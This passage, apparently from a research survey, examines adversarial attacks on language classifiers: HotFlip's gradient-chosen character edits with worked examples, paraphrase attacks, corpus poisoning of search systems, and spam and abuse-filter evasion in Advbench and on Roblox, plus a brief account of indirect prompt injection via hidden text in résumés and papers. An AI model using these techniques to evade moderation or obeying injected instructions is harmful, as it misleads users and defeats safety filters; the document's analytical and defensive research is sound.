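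3. It sends these sentences to the classifier and uses the returned probabilities to calculate a loss for each.
4. It shifts the average of the noise towards values that produced low losses, and starts again with a new batch.

For a candidate sentence *x\** and an original *x* with correct label *y*, the loss is

*L*(*x\**) = max(0, log *F*(*x\**)ᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ log *F*(*x\**)ᵢ) + *λD*(*x*, *x\**)

Here *F*(*x\**)ᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to label *i*. The first term falls to zero once some wrong label is as probable as the correct one. *D* measures how much the two sentences differ in meaning, computed from the vectors a language model assigns to their words, and *λ* sets the weight of *D*.

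The table gives the success rates of this attack and of the best competing attacks that use less information, all against BERT, a widely used language model from 2018.

| | Short news items | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Using probabilities (Moraffah and Liu) | 81.2% | 62.2% |
| Using labels only | 71.3% | 49.8% |
| Using no feedback | 66.8% | 38.2% |

Seeing the model's probabilities helped attackers, especially on the longer film reviews. But on news items, attackers who paraphrased without any feedback still changed the model's label two-thirds of the time. These rates don't measure whether the correct label stayed the same. Moraffah and Liu separately report a computed score for similarity of meaning, which on the news items was 0.72 for their own attack and 0.58 for the paraphrase network of Iyyer and colleagues.

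### Paraphrases that change the meaning

An automatic paraphrase may say something different from the original. The examples that Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) give in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* show how easily this happens. Their attack adjusts a language model separately for each input until it produces a rewrite that should fool the target. It does this by reducing

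*L* = *β*(1 − *DL*(*x′*, *x*))² − log(1 − *C*ᵧ(*x′*))

*C*ᵧ(*x′*) is the probability of the correct label for the rewrite *x′*, according to a substitute classifier that the attackers train because they can't see inside the target. *DL* estimates the edit distance, the number of words that differ between the rewrite and the original *x*. The first term, weighted by *β*, penalizes estimates far from 1 to discourage rewrites that change more than one word.

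Neither term measures meaning, and some rewrites change it. "Flat, misguided comedy" became "a witty and misguide good comedy", which could reasonably be classified as positive. "A rehash of every gangster movie from the past decade" became a rehash of "every good film", and an actor's "solid performance" became "a 1964 performance". Fursov and colleagues present the rewrites as similar in meaning to the originals, and some are, such as a request to call a cab to the airport that became a request to find a taxi.

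Chen and colleagues objected that an attacker would need a paraphrasing model. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2022, when using such a model meant installing and running research software. Now anyone can ask a chatbot to reword a paragraph, and the result is usually fluent. Chen and colleagues also grant that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, so an easy way to produce fluent variants would be useful to attackers.

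Better paraphrasing doesn't guarantee better attacks. An attack tries many rewordings and keeps the ones that change the model's answer, and a rewording is more likely to change the answer if it alters the meaning. Suppose that 95% of a program's paraphrases are faithful, and that the target model errs on 2% of those but changes its answer on 60% of the unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 paraphrases, the attack would find 19 real errors and 30 changes of meaning, so 30 of its 49 reported successes would be false. If the model improved and erred on only 1% of the faithful paraphrases, the share of false successes would rise further.

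Experiments show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues' sentences differed more from the originals when the target model was more accurate, and many of the successful additions that GPT-4o wrote for Rajeev and colleagues changed the meaning of the problem. GPT-4o writes far better English than the paraphrase networks of 2018, so a lack of fluency doesn't explain these changes in meaning.

Researchers can avoid the problem by making only changes that are safe by construction, as Jiang and Zhai did with their puzzles about people in a line. Otherwise someone has to check the successful attacks, which requires some of the same labour that made AddSent impractical.

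### Text written by strangers

AddSent works only if the attacker can add to the text the model reads. This was a strange assumption in 2017, because reading comprehension models were research programs run on a fixed set of Wikipedia paragraphs.

Systems built on language models now routinely search the web, open emails and summarize documents, so anyone who publishes a page or sends a message can give them text to read. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they put instructions in that text and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives the user's instructions and the outside text as one stream and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés to get a better rating from screening software, and in early 2025 researchers found academic papers containing hidden instructions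 for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict.

These people would meet Gilmer and colleagues' standard for realistic attackers. They want a particular result from a real system, and they have a reason to add text rather than alter it, since they control only their own documents. Visible edits are also much less of a concern here, because a recruiter who reads only the software's rating never sees the added sentence, whatever colour it is.

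Prompt injection shows that the attacker's position in AddSent has become realistic, but not that the method has. It works by giving the model instructions, while the sentence about Jeff Dean is just a statement about somebody else. The closest present-day equivalent of AddSent would be a company publishing a page worded like a question shoppers often ask, with its own product as the apparent answer. The damage done by Lee and colleagues' "hard negatives", passages written to resemble the question, suggests that such text can still do harm without containing instructions.

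But those passages only had to make the model answer incorrectly, and the company needs it to be wrong in a particular way. Gilmer and colleagues call this a targeted attack, and it is harder. The 2017 models were easy to steer, since nearly all their wrong answers under AddSent came from the added sentence. A lower average score doesn't show that newer models can be steered as easily.

### Research problems and threats

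An experiment can be worth doing even if no attacker would ever copy it. In the March 2019 post *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Catherine Olsson wrote that machine learning experts usually know the difference between the two, but that people in media and policy often miss it. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gives an example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A small change to a picture of a cat can make a classifier call it guacamole. Carlini says that nobody is going to do this to anyone, but that it points to "something fundamental" about how machine learning models behave.

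A research problem doesn't need an attacker, but researchers should learn something from it beyond how to do well on that problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small changes to images as a toy problem that would be easy to measure and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. The solutions that worked best seemed not to carry over. Goodfellow, also a co-author of the 2018 paper, adds in a footnote that such research may still have implications for security later on. Researchers did learn something broader from AddSent, because it exposed a reliance on matching words that the models' ordinary scores had hidden.

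Most of the objections don't apply when the attacks are used to test a model. A developer testing a model already has the questions, can pay crowd workers, and controls all the text the model reads. The objection to gibberish still partly applies, because a model's response to ten random words may reveal little about how it handles normal text. Changes of meaning are the main problem, because they can make a test count correct answers as errors. They may matter less to a spammer, who can accept a changed sentence as long as it still advertises the product.

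Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers either to describe a realistic attacker or to give a different reason for their work. Jia and Liang gave a different reason, and they mention spam detection only as a task where resisting attacks might be a goal in itself. The criticism that attacks are unrealistic therefore does not apply to their work, though it is fair against papers that claimed to expose security problems and then tested their attacks on film reviews. Chen and colleagues make this criticism mainly of those papers, and say that most earlier methods remain useful for purposes other than security.

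They also make an argument that counts against AddAny even as a test. An outsider attacking a real filter usually sees only its decisions, while developers improving their own model have its parameters, so attacks that rely on probabilities alone suit neither very well. A developer can use gradients instead of trying 30 words at each position and querying the model for each one.

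## HotFlip: choosing small edits by gradient

Anyone who has a model's parameters can estimate which edit to a text would raise the model's loss most. Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip on this idea to study worst cases. They thought earlier attacks could miss these cases because most relied on rules of thumb. Some earlier attacks also changed a lot of text. Belinkov and Bisk, for example, caused errors in translation systems by putting typos into every word of a sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead limited the number of edits and studied how much damage an attacker could do by choosing those that raised the loss most.

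Ebrahimi et al. cite Jia and Liang as part of a growing interest in how language systems fail, and again as a precedent for an attack that barely affects human readers. They do not argue that sentence-level attacks are unrealistic. The closest thing to a criticism is in the lead author's dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, where Ebrahimi (2018) writes that black-box attacks "often rely on task-related knowledge" and gives Jia and Liang's as an example. AddSent's rules turn questions into statements, so they can't be used against a spam filter. HotFlip relies instead on gradients, which any neural network has.

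The first example in Ebrahimi's dissertation is an accident in which Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into a threat, which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had mistaken one word for another that differed by a single character. Ebrahimi argues for studying the worst errors that changing a few characters can cause, partly because this may prevent such incidents.

### From a small step to a whole letter

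The method Goodfellow and colleagues used to attack image models doesn't work directly on text, since no character lies partway between two letters. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues tried to solve this by shifting a word's vector, then replacing the word with a real one whose vector was nearby. Their attack fooled the classifier, but it also turned "I wouldn't rent this" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this".

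HotFlip considers only edits that produce real text and uses the gradient to rank them. In the alphabet a, b, c, d, the letter "d" is (0, 0, 0, 1) and "b" is (0, 1, 0, 0), so flipping "d" to "b" adds the vector (0, 1, 0, −1). Every flip adds −1 in the slot of the old letter, +1 in the slot of the new one, and 0 everywhere else in the text.

The effect of a small change *v* on the loss *J* is approximately the slope of the loss in that direction:

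*J*(*x* + *v*) ≈ *J*(*x*) + ∇ₓ*J* · *v*

The dot means that matching entries are multiplied together and the results added up. Since a flip has only two entries that aren't zero, nearly everything drops out. Write *g*(*p*, *s*) for the gradient's entry for symbol *s* at position *p*. The estimated effect of flipping letter *a* to letter *b* at that position is then

*g*(*p*, *b*) − *g*(*p*, *a*)

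One forward pass through the network gives the loss, and one backward pass gives all the values of *g*. HotFlip subtracts the current letter's value of *g* from the new letter's for every position and every possible new letter, then makes the flip with the largest difference.

In practice a network doesn't work on one-hot vectors for long. It looks up each character in a table and replaces it with a short list of numbers, its embedding. Ebrahimi points out that this lookup is the same as multiplying the one-hot vector by the table, so the gradient can pass back through it by the ordinary chain rule. If *e*(*a*) and *e*(*b*) are the embeddings of the two letters and *h* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, the estimate becomes

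(*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)) · *h*

The estimate is reliable when the two embeddings are close together, because the flip is then a small step. If they are far apart, the slope of the loss may change between them, making the estimate less accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose the alphabet is a, b and c, and the text is "ab". A simple model gives each letter a score depending on its position and adds the two scores to get a total, *t*. The correct total is 0, and the loss is *t*². The scores are as follows.

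| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| Second position | −2 | −1 | 1 |

For "ab" the total *t* is 2 − 1 = 1, so the loss *t*² is also 1. The slope of *t*² is 2*t*, so each entry of the gradient is 2*t* times the letter's score. Since *t* is 1, the entries are twice the scores, which gives (4, 6, −6) for the first position and (−4, −2, 2) for the second. Four flips are possible, two at each position.

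| Flip | New text | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter to b | bb | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| First letter to c | cb | −6 − 4 = −10 | 16 − 1 = 15 |
| Second letter to a | aa | −4 + 2 = −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Second letter to c | ac | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

HotFlip changes the second letter to "c" because that flip has the highest estimate. The largest single entry in the gradient is the 6 for "b" in the first position, but that flip also removes the "a" already there, whose entry is 4, so its estimate is only 2. If HotFlip didn't subtract the old letter's entry, it would choose this flip instead.

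HotFlip's choice is good but not the best. Changing the first letter to "c" would have raised the loss by 15, but HotFlip ranks that flip last. At "ab" the total is slightly above zero, so going by the slope, lowering it should reduce the loss. But the flip to "c" lowers the total past zero to −4, where the loss is much higher. Real networks are far more complicated, but their loss also curves.

A black-box attacker who tried all four flips would have found the best one. In the dissertation, Ebrahimi treats the error caused by a white-box attack as an upper bound on what black-box attacks can do. This is true for a perfect white-box attacker, who can always copy a black-box attack, but HotFlip gives up some accuracy for speed, so a black-box attacker with enough queries could in principle beat it.

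### Insertions, deletions and several edits at once

HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a chain of flips. The classifier stores every word in a fixed number of places and fills the unused ones with blanks, so inserting a letter moves the rest of the word one place to the right. Turning "you" into "yoTu" takes two flips, because the third place changes from "u" to "T" and the fourth from a blank to "u". Deleting the first letter of "lowered" takes seven, because every place in the word changes. HotFlip adds the estimates for the individual flips to get the estimate for the whole chain.

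A long chain would have an advantage because its sum has more terms, so HotFlip divides each sum by the length of the vector that represents the edit. The vector for a chain of *N* flips has *N* entries of −1 and *N* of +1, so its length is √(2*N*). The deletion in "lowered" needs a sum about 2.6 times as large as a single flip's to rank equally.

One edit is often not enough to change the label, and HotFlip uses a beam search to find edits that work well together. It starts by keeping the *b* edits with the highest estimates, where *b* is the beam width. It then computes a new gradient for each of the *b* altered texts, looks for the best edits to add, and again keeps only the *b* best sequences. This continues until the budget of *r* edits runs out. A sequence of three edits has the score

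score(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃) = ∂*J*(*x*₀)/∂*c*₁ + ∂*J*(*x*₁)/∂*c*₂ + ∂*J*(*x*₂)/∂*c*₃

where *x*₀ is the original text, *x*₁ the text after the first edit and *x*₂ the text after the second. With a beam width of 1 this is a greedy search, which takes the best-looking edit each time and never reconsiders.

The search needs a new gradient after every edit because each edit changes the effect of the next. In the toy example, going from "ab" to "ac" raises the total from 1 to 3, which triples every entry of the gradient. The estimated increase in loss from changing the first letter to "b" is now 6 instead of 2, and a greedy search with two edits ends at "bc", where the loss is 16. The text with the highest loss is "ca", at 25. A beam search of width 2 also misses it, because every route to "ca" begins with one of the two flips that had the lowest estimates.

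### What the shortcut saves

Instead of estimating the effect of each edit, a beam search could make each edit and run the model on the result. For a text of *L* characters and an alphabet of |*V*| symbols, this would take about *b* × *r* × *L* × |*V*| forward passes. HotFlip takes about *b* × *r* forward passes and as many backward passes, regardless of the text's length or the alphabet's size.

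Suppose the beam width is 10, the attack can make up to 5 edits, the text has 200 characters and the alphabet has 70 symbols. The exact search takes about 10 × 5 × 200 × 70 = 700,000 forward passes. HotFlip takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, which is typical, HotFlip's total is equivalent to about 150 forward passes, and the exact search takes more than 4,000 times as much computation.

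Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted this speed largely so that they could generate adversarial examples while training a model. The method is less attractive for someone with many texts to alter. *White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip reuses nothing from one example to the next, so the attacker has to repeat the whole search for every text.

HotFlip can also take much longer when a single text has to work against many inputs. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues used it to write passages that a search system would return for as many questions as possible. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the attack in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, and generating one passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about four hours on a modern graphics processor. Computing a separate gradient for every pairing of the passage with a question took up most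 of that time.

Li and colleagues cut the time to 15 minutes by simplifying the calculation. The search system represents each question and each passage as a list of numbers and scores a pair by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A passage's average score over many questions therefore equals its score against the average of those questions' lists, so the attack needs only one gradient. The faster attack was about as effective as the original on two of the five search models they compared and usually somewhat more effective on the other three.

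### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news items in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. They trained a character-level classifier on 120,000 items, and it misclassified 8.27% of the 7,600 test items before any attack. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in an item and used a beam width of 10. An edit could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, which ruled out changes such as "mood" to "moon" that might alter the item's meaning.

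An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label with at least a set level of confidence. HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of items even when the classifier had to be 90% confident in the wrong label. In a separate test that allowed only flips and set no confidence threshold, it succeeded on 98.16%. Greedy search succeeded less often than beam search, especially at high confidence thresholds.

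At a threshold of 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight edits in a 200-character item. The paper's single-letter examples, such as "mooP", therefore use fewer edits than usual. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

For comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran an attack that had no access to the parameters. It made random character changes, queried the classifier and continued greedily. It was stronger than Belinkov and Bisk's version because it could use any character, not just neighbouring keys on a keyboard. HotFlip still did much more damage. This shows that gradients are much better than random guessing, but random guessing is a weak baseline. An outsider who can read the classifier's probabilities could first find out which words matter and then alter only those.

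Crowd workers' median accuracy was less than two points lower on the altered items. The test used 600 items, half of them altered, and at least three workers labeled each one. The result supports the claim that the original labels were still correct. It is weaker evidence for Ebrahimi and colleagues' broader conclusion that the edits rarely change the meaning of a sentence, because the workers only had to choose one of four topics. A reader can tell that a story is about sport even when several of its words are illegible.

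### Why one letter does so much damage

HotFlip succeeded partly because it attacked a character-level model. Such a model builds a representation for any string from its letters, so the representation of a misspelled word can end up close to that of a completely different word. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and treats any string outside it as "unknown", so it loses the information from a misspelled word.

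Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up which words the news classifier represented most similarly to some of the altered ones.

| Original | Altered | Words with the most similar representations |
|---|---|---|
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

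The original word was not among the five nearest in any of these cases. The model in effect treated "loral" as something like "moral", where a person would see a typo for "local". Facebook's translation error was of the same kind, though nobody planned it. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that character-level models are more prone to such errors because their representations are packed more densely, so a small change is more likely to move a word's representation close to that of another word.

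### Swapping whole words

The same calculation works for words, with one slot for each word in the vocabulary instead of one for each letter. The difficulty is that a word swap is much more likely than a typo to change what a text means. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added three constraints when they attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative:

- The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same direction.
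- The two words must be the same part of speech.
- The old word must not be a stop word, such as "the" or "of", and the new word must not be another form of the old one.

With these constraints and one or two swaps per review, HotFlip produced 41 adversarial examples, covering 2% of the reviews the classifier had labeled correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues accept that such examples "pose less threat" to a word-level model. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) conclude that the method performs well but yields too few examples for large experiments.

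The gap between 98% and 2% doesn't fairly compare the two kinds of model, because the tasks were different and the attacker could change a tenth of the characters in a news item but only one or two words in a review. Still, the method for choosing edits was the same in both experiments, so most of the gap must come from the models and from what the attacker was allowed to change. A gradient can find the most damaging permitted edit, but that doesn't help much if hardly any permitted edits do damage.

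The yield may be low because the classifier was robust to changes that keep the meaning, or only because the constraints left few words to try. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report how many swaps passed the constraints but failed to fool the classifier, so the results can't separate these explanations. A threshold of 0.8 is strict, and many ordinary words have few neighbours that close.

Even these constraints didn't always preserve the meaning. In most of the published examples the new word fits, as when "intriguing" becomes "interesting" or "pleasing" becomes "satisfying". But in a review saying that the actor Culkin "exudes none of the charm" needed to hold an audience, HotFlip changed "exudes" to "infuses". The two verbs have similar embeddings but different meanings, and the new sentence sounds unnatural. It still counts as an adversarial example because the review remains negative.

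### How often the gradient is right

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, later tested the estimate on real networks by comparing its ranking of replacement tokens with the true ranking, found by trying the replacements. The gradient picked the best replacement 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, but the gradient is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

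Most later methods take the candidates with the highest estimates, run the model on each, and keep the one that does the most damage. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make language models malfunction, instead considers only tokens close to the current one. The slope is most reliable there, so it can test smaller batches.

Su and colleagues also criticize HotFlip for looking for replacements at only one randomly chosen position, which can make the search test the same candidates repeatedly. This describes the version that Zhong and colleagues used on search systems, but the original HotFlip compared all positions. Su and colleagues' method also considers every position, taking a few candidates from each. Its shortlist contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the shortlist from a single random position.

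### Gradient-chosen and random swaps

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared gradient-chosen token swaps with random ones on six language models. They picked random positions in Wikipedia passages. At each position, their version of HotFlip used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the loss most, or kept the original token if none raised it. The loss measures how improbable the text is under the model, averaged over tokens. For the comparison, they put a random token at every position that HotFlip had changed.

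| | HotFlip, up to 5% of tokens | Random, same positions | HotFlip, up to 30% of tokens | Random, same positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

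HotFlip raised the loss more than random swaps did in every case. It also changed the models' continuations more, though by a smaller margin when it could alter 30% of the tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.92 on the unaltered passages, and random swaps raised it a little over 60% as much as HotFlip did.

The comparison also favours HotFlip because it could try 50 tokens at each position, while the random attack tried only one. In another experiment, Chan and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist on the smallest GPT-2 model, with up to 30% of the tokens open to change. The loss was 8.52 with random tokens, 8.91 with only the gradient's first choice, and 11.65 with 100 candidates. Most of HotFlip's advantage therefore came from testing multiple candidates. The 8.91 probably understates how good the gradient's first choices were, because that attack left a token alone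 whenever the swap didn't raise the loss, and so may have made fewer changes than the random one.

Chan and colleagues didn't compare their shortlist with 50 random tokens at each position, which would have shown how much the gradient helps. Su and colleagues ran a similar comparison on search models, giving HotFlip and a random method shortlists of 150 candidates each. They planted one passage among 10,000 and counted how often it appeared in the top 20 results for new questions. Against a search model called ANCE, HotFlip's passage reached the top 20 for 65.7% of questions and the random method's for 31.0%. Against Contriever, the figures were 91.1% and 80.2%, and against the most resistant model they were 2.0% and 1.7%. The gradient can therefore double an attack's success or make almost no difference, depending on the target model.

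None of the six language models is current. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the largest models have about 1.5 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues compute the loss over the whole altered text, including the tokens that the attack put in, which any competent reader would find improbable, so a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model made a mistake. The attack also didn't have to preserve the text's meaning. Choosing swaps by gradient still disrupts the models more than choosing them at random, but the experiment doesn't show that a few inconspicuous edits can make a modern model answer wrongly.

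### Misleading gradients and cheaper ones

The gradient that selects a flip also indicates which words a model's answer depends on, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) discusses HotFlip as a link between attacking models and explaining them. Both uses assume that the gradient reflects how the model reaches its answer, but a model's owner can make the gradient misleading, as *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows with sentiment classifiers. On the ordinary classifier, HotFlip changed the prediction with a single swap for 31.7% of the texts. On one manipulated classifier, a similar share needed two swaps, and HotFlip usually began by replacing the first word. On another, it wasted its first attempts on stop words.

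This slowed HotFlip but didn't stop it, and an attacker who suspects such a trick can test candidate edits directly. Ebrahimi cites work on images showing that defences based on hiding gradients tend to give a false sense of security.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a simple linear formula that predicts the gradient from numbers the network already computes on its forward pass. In attacks on the safeguards of three language models, this made the search for token swaps roughly 1.5 to 3 times faster with about the same success rate. The attacker has to fit the formula to each model using real gradients from that model, so the method only helps someone who already has full access.

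## The view that real attackers use crude edits

A third position in the debate is that neither sentence-level attacks nor gradient methods resemble what real attackers do. On this view, people who evade spam or abuse filters see only whether a message gets through, know little about machine learning, and don't mind if their edits show. They misspell a word or add a few harmless words, then try again. Chen and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in research on text, and they built a benchmark to test it.

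### Four purposes and four complaints

Chen and colleagues say that adversarial examples serve four purposes. In security, they reveal how someone could get past a working filter. In evaluation, they test how well a model copes with varied input. In explanation, they help show why a model makes its decisions. In augmentation, researchers add them to the training data to make a model more robust. These purposes need different rules. For instance, an example used for training should be well written and close to the original, but an abusive message doesn't have to be either to get past a filter.

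According to Chen and colleagues, most papers confuse these purposes, claiming to expose security problems while following rules that suit other aims. Of the eleven attack papers in their survey, only three tested fake news or hate speech. The rest used tasks such as classifying reviews by sentiment or news by topic.

They make four complaints about such attacks:

- Most of them search for edits with the help of the target model's gradients or probabilities, which a filter doesn't reveal.
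- They obey needless constraints that keep the edits inconspicuous.
- They often query the target model hundreds of times for a single text.
- They use language models or dictionary databases, as if every attacker were an expert in language processing.

Edits meant to be inconspicuous can also ruin the message. PWWS, an attack from 2019 that swaps words for synonyms, turned a vulgar joke about a toaster into "I was all over the bally topographic because the wassailer have breast". Chen and colleagues compare this with a crude edit that breaks up the swear word and adds some friendly words at the end, which leaves the joke intact.

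They therefore give top priority to an attacker's goals of fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning, and saving queries and computing time. Small edits and good writing have lower priority, so an attacker should sacrifice them when the goals conflict.

### Ten datasets, decisions only

The benchmark, Advbench, contains ten datasets for five tasks: detecting abuse, spam, fake reviews, unreliable news and sensitive information. Chen and colleagues also wrote an attack, ROCKET, which combines misspellings with added distracting words. They took its rules from real users' posts, practitioners' experience, competition reports, research papers and their own intuition. The papers include HotFlip, whose edits anyone can type, though few people could calculate which ones to make.

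The target model was BERT, which classified between 92.1% and 99.7% of the unaltered texts correctly, depending on the dataset. All attacks had decision-based access. The table gives attack success rates for ROCKET and two of the five older attacks. BERT-Attack replaces words with words a language model suggests, and DeepWordBug misspells words. The DeepWordBug figures are for the stronger of two settings.

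| Dataset | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets (HSOL) | 14 | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 22 | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| Sensitive information (FAS) | 29 | 92.4% | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| Abusive Wikipedia comments | 58 | 40.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| Computer-written reviews | 67 | 94.6% | 68.8% | 97.2% |
| Unverified Amazon reviews | 100 | 43.0% | 12.4% | 38.7% |
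| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 309 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Spam (Enron) | 312 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Unreliable news | 499 | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Satirical news | 647 | 30.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that ROCKET is superior overall, but success rates alone don't support this. BERT-Attack had the highest rate on five datasets and ROCKET on four, and DeepWordBug beat both on the abusive tweets.

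ROCKET looks better if the number of queries also matters. It averaged 18.5 queries per tweet, while BERT-Attack averaged 139. On unreliable news, the two succeeded about equally often, but ROCKET used about 300 queries per article and BERT-Attack almost 4,000. DeepWordBug, however, needed only 21.7 queries per tweet, so ROCKET's advantage over it is slight.

The best argument for ROCKET is that its edits preserve the attacker's meaning. Annotators compared 100 altered texts per attack with the originals and rated how well the harmful meaning had survived, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). On abuse, ROCKET scored 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.03 and BERT-Attack 0.35. BERT-Attack apparently got many abusive posts past the filter by removing the abuse, in which case the filter was right to let them through.

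Weighting each attack's success rate by how well it kept the meaning gives a rough combined measure. If a score of 2 counts as a full success and a score of 1 as half, ROCKET's 72.4% on the tweets stays at about 72%, while DeepWordBug's rate falls from 85.4% to 44% and BERT-Attack's from 56.8% to 10%. These figures are approximate because the ratings cover both abuse datasets together, but the gaps are wide. On fake reviews, DeepWordBug kept the meaning better than ROCKET (2.00 against 1.78), but ROCKET still comes out ahead because it fooled the filter much more often.

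### How realistic is ROCKET?

ROCKET's success on abuse depends on heavy padding. Its edits to the tweets averaged 1,083 characters, nearly all of them distracting words added to tweets that averaged 14 words. Twitter allowed 280 characters per post at the time, so most users couldn't have posted the edited tweets. The edits to the Wikipedia comments were just as long.

The padding also explains a result that surprised Chen and colleagues. A language model rated ROCKET's altered tweets as more fluent than the originals, even though they contained about 45 more grammatical errors each. Chen and colleagues suspect the model was trained on a lot of informal text. A simpler explanation is that the padding repeats a single word many times, and a repeated word is easy to predict.

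The comparison favoured ROCKET in other ways too. The five older attacks were designed to use the model's probabilities, but Chen and colleagues gave them only its decisions. They cited Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, which was designed to use only decisions, but didn't test it. They also adjusted ROCKET's settings for each task according to how well it worked, and chose its padding by counting which words were more common in labelled examples of acceptable text. Lowd and Meek's spammer did much the same in 2005, but an angry commenter seems unlikely to do so.

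No attack got more than 6.5% of spam through the filter. On news, only BERT-Attack against satire clearly exceeded that rate, and it used more than 5,000 queries per article. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates to the lack of probabilities and the filter's high accuracy. Length may be another reason, since success rates were generally lower on longer texts, where a few edits change a smaller share of the words.

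The datasets may also have made spam too easy to detect. In the Enron collection, the legitimate emails come from a few people's mailboxes and the spam comes from elsewhere. BERT could therefore have learned to recognize whose mailbox an email came from, and a spammer's edits would hardly affect that. A spam filter for the general public couldn't rely on this difference, so the low success rates are weak evidence of how safe real filters are.

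The satire dataset is an odd choice for a study of real attackers. Its articles come from 14 websites that openly publish satire, so their writers have no need to disguise it.

The benchmark did show that a defence can target the wrong attacks. Chen and colleagues tried one that looks for suspicious word substitutions by comparing how common the words are. It detected 89.8% of the altered tweets with which PWWS had fooled BERT, but only 30.0% of ROCKET's and 1.4% of DeepWordBug's.

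### What people do when a filter stops them

Chen and colleagues illustrated their claim about real attackers with five social media posts in Chinese. Three of the posts had characters altered, and two had distracting text added. The posts show that such tricks exist, but five examples are too few to show how common they are.

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, February 2017) was an early demonstration that crude edits could work on a commercial system. The researchers took nine insulting phrases from the Perspective website and misspelled the insults or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. This lowered the phrases' toxicity scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Doubling one letter in "idiot" lowered one score from 84% to 20%. Alterations that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker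 could have built up a dictionary of them.

Researchers ran these tests on an early version of Perspective and could see its scores. Hosseini and colleagues also found that the system was somewhat robust to random misspellings, so an attacker who couldn't see the scores might have needed more attempts.

Better evidence comes from Roblox, a games platform popular with children, whose filter replaces forbidden words in the chat with hash marks. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded about two million messages from four games and studied 94 users whose messages the filter had masked at least seven times. As Chen and colleagues would expect, these users responded by trial and error, changing spellings, replacing letters with symbols, and using abbreviations that other players would understand. After the filter masked the name of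 the chat app Discord, one user called it "the app that starts with disco" and explained in two more messages that it ends with "rd".

That user had split one word across several messages, which was the technique that Kaushik and colleagues saw most often. ROCKET, HotFlip and the paraphrase attacks can't do this because they all alter one text at a time. Kaushik and colleagues don't list padding with distracting words, which helped ROCKET a lot. Padding would make little sense against a filter that masks individual words.

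Roblox users also learn more than whether a message passed, because the filter often masks only part of it, which shows them exactly which words to change. The study doesn't measure how often each technique succeeded, and it deliberately sampled people whom the filter had stopped many times, so it doesn't show how ordinary users behave.

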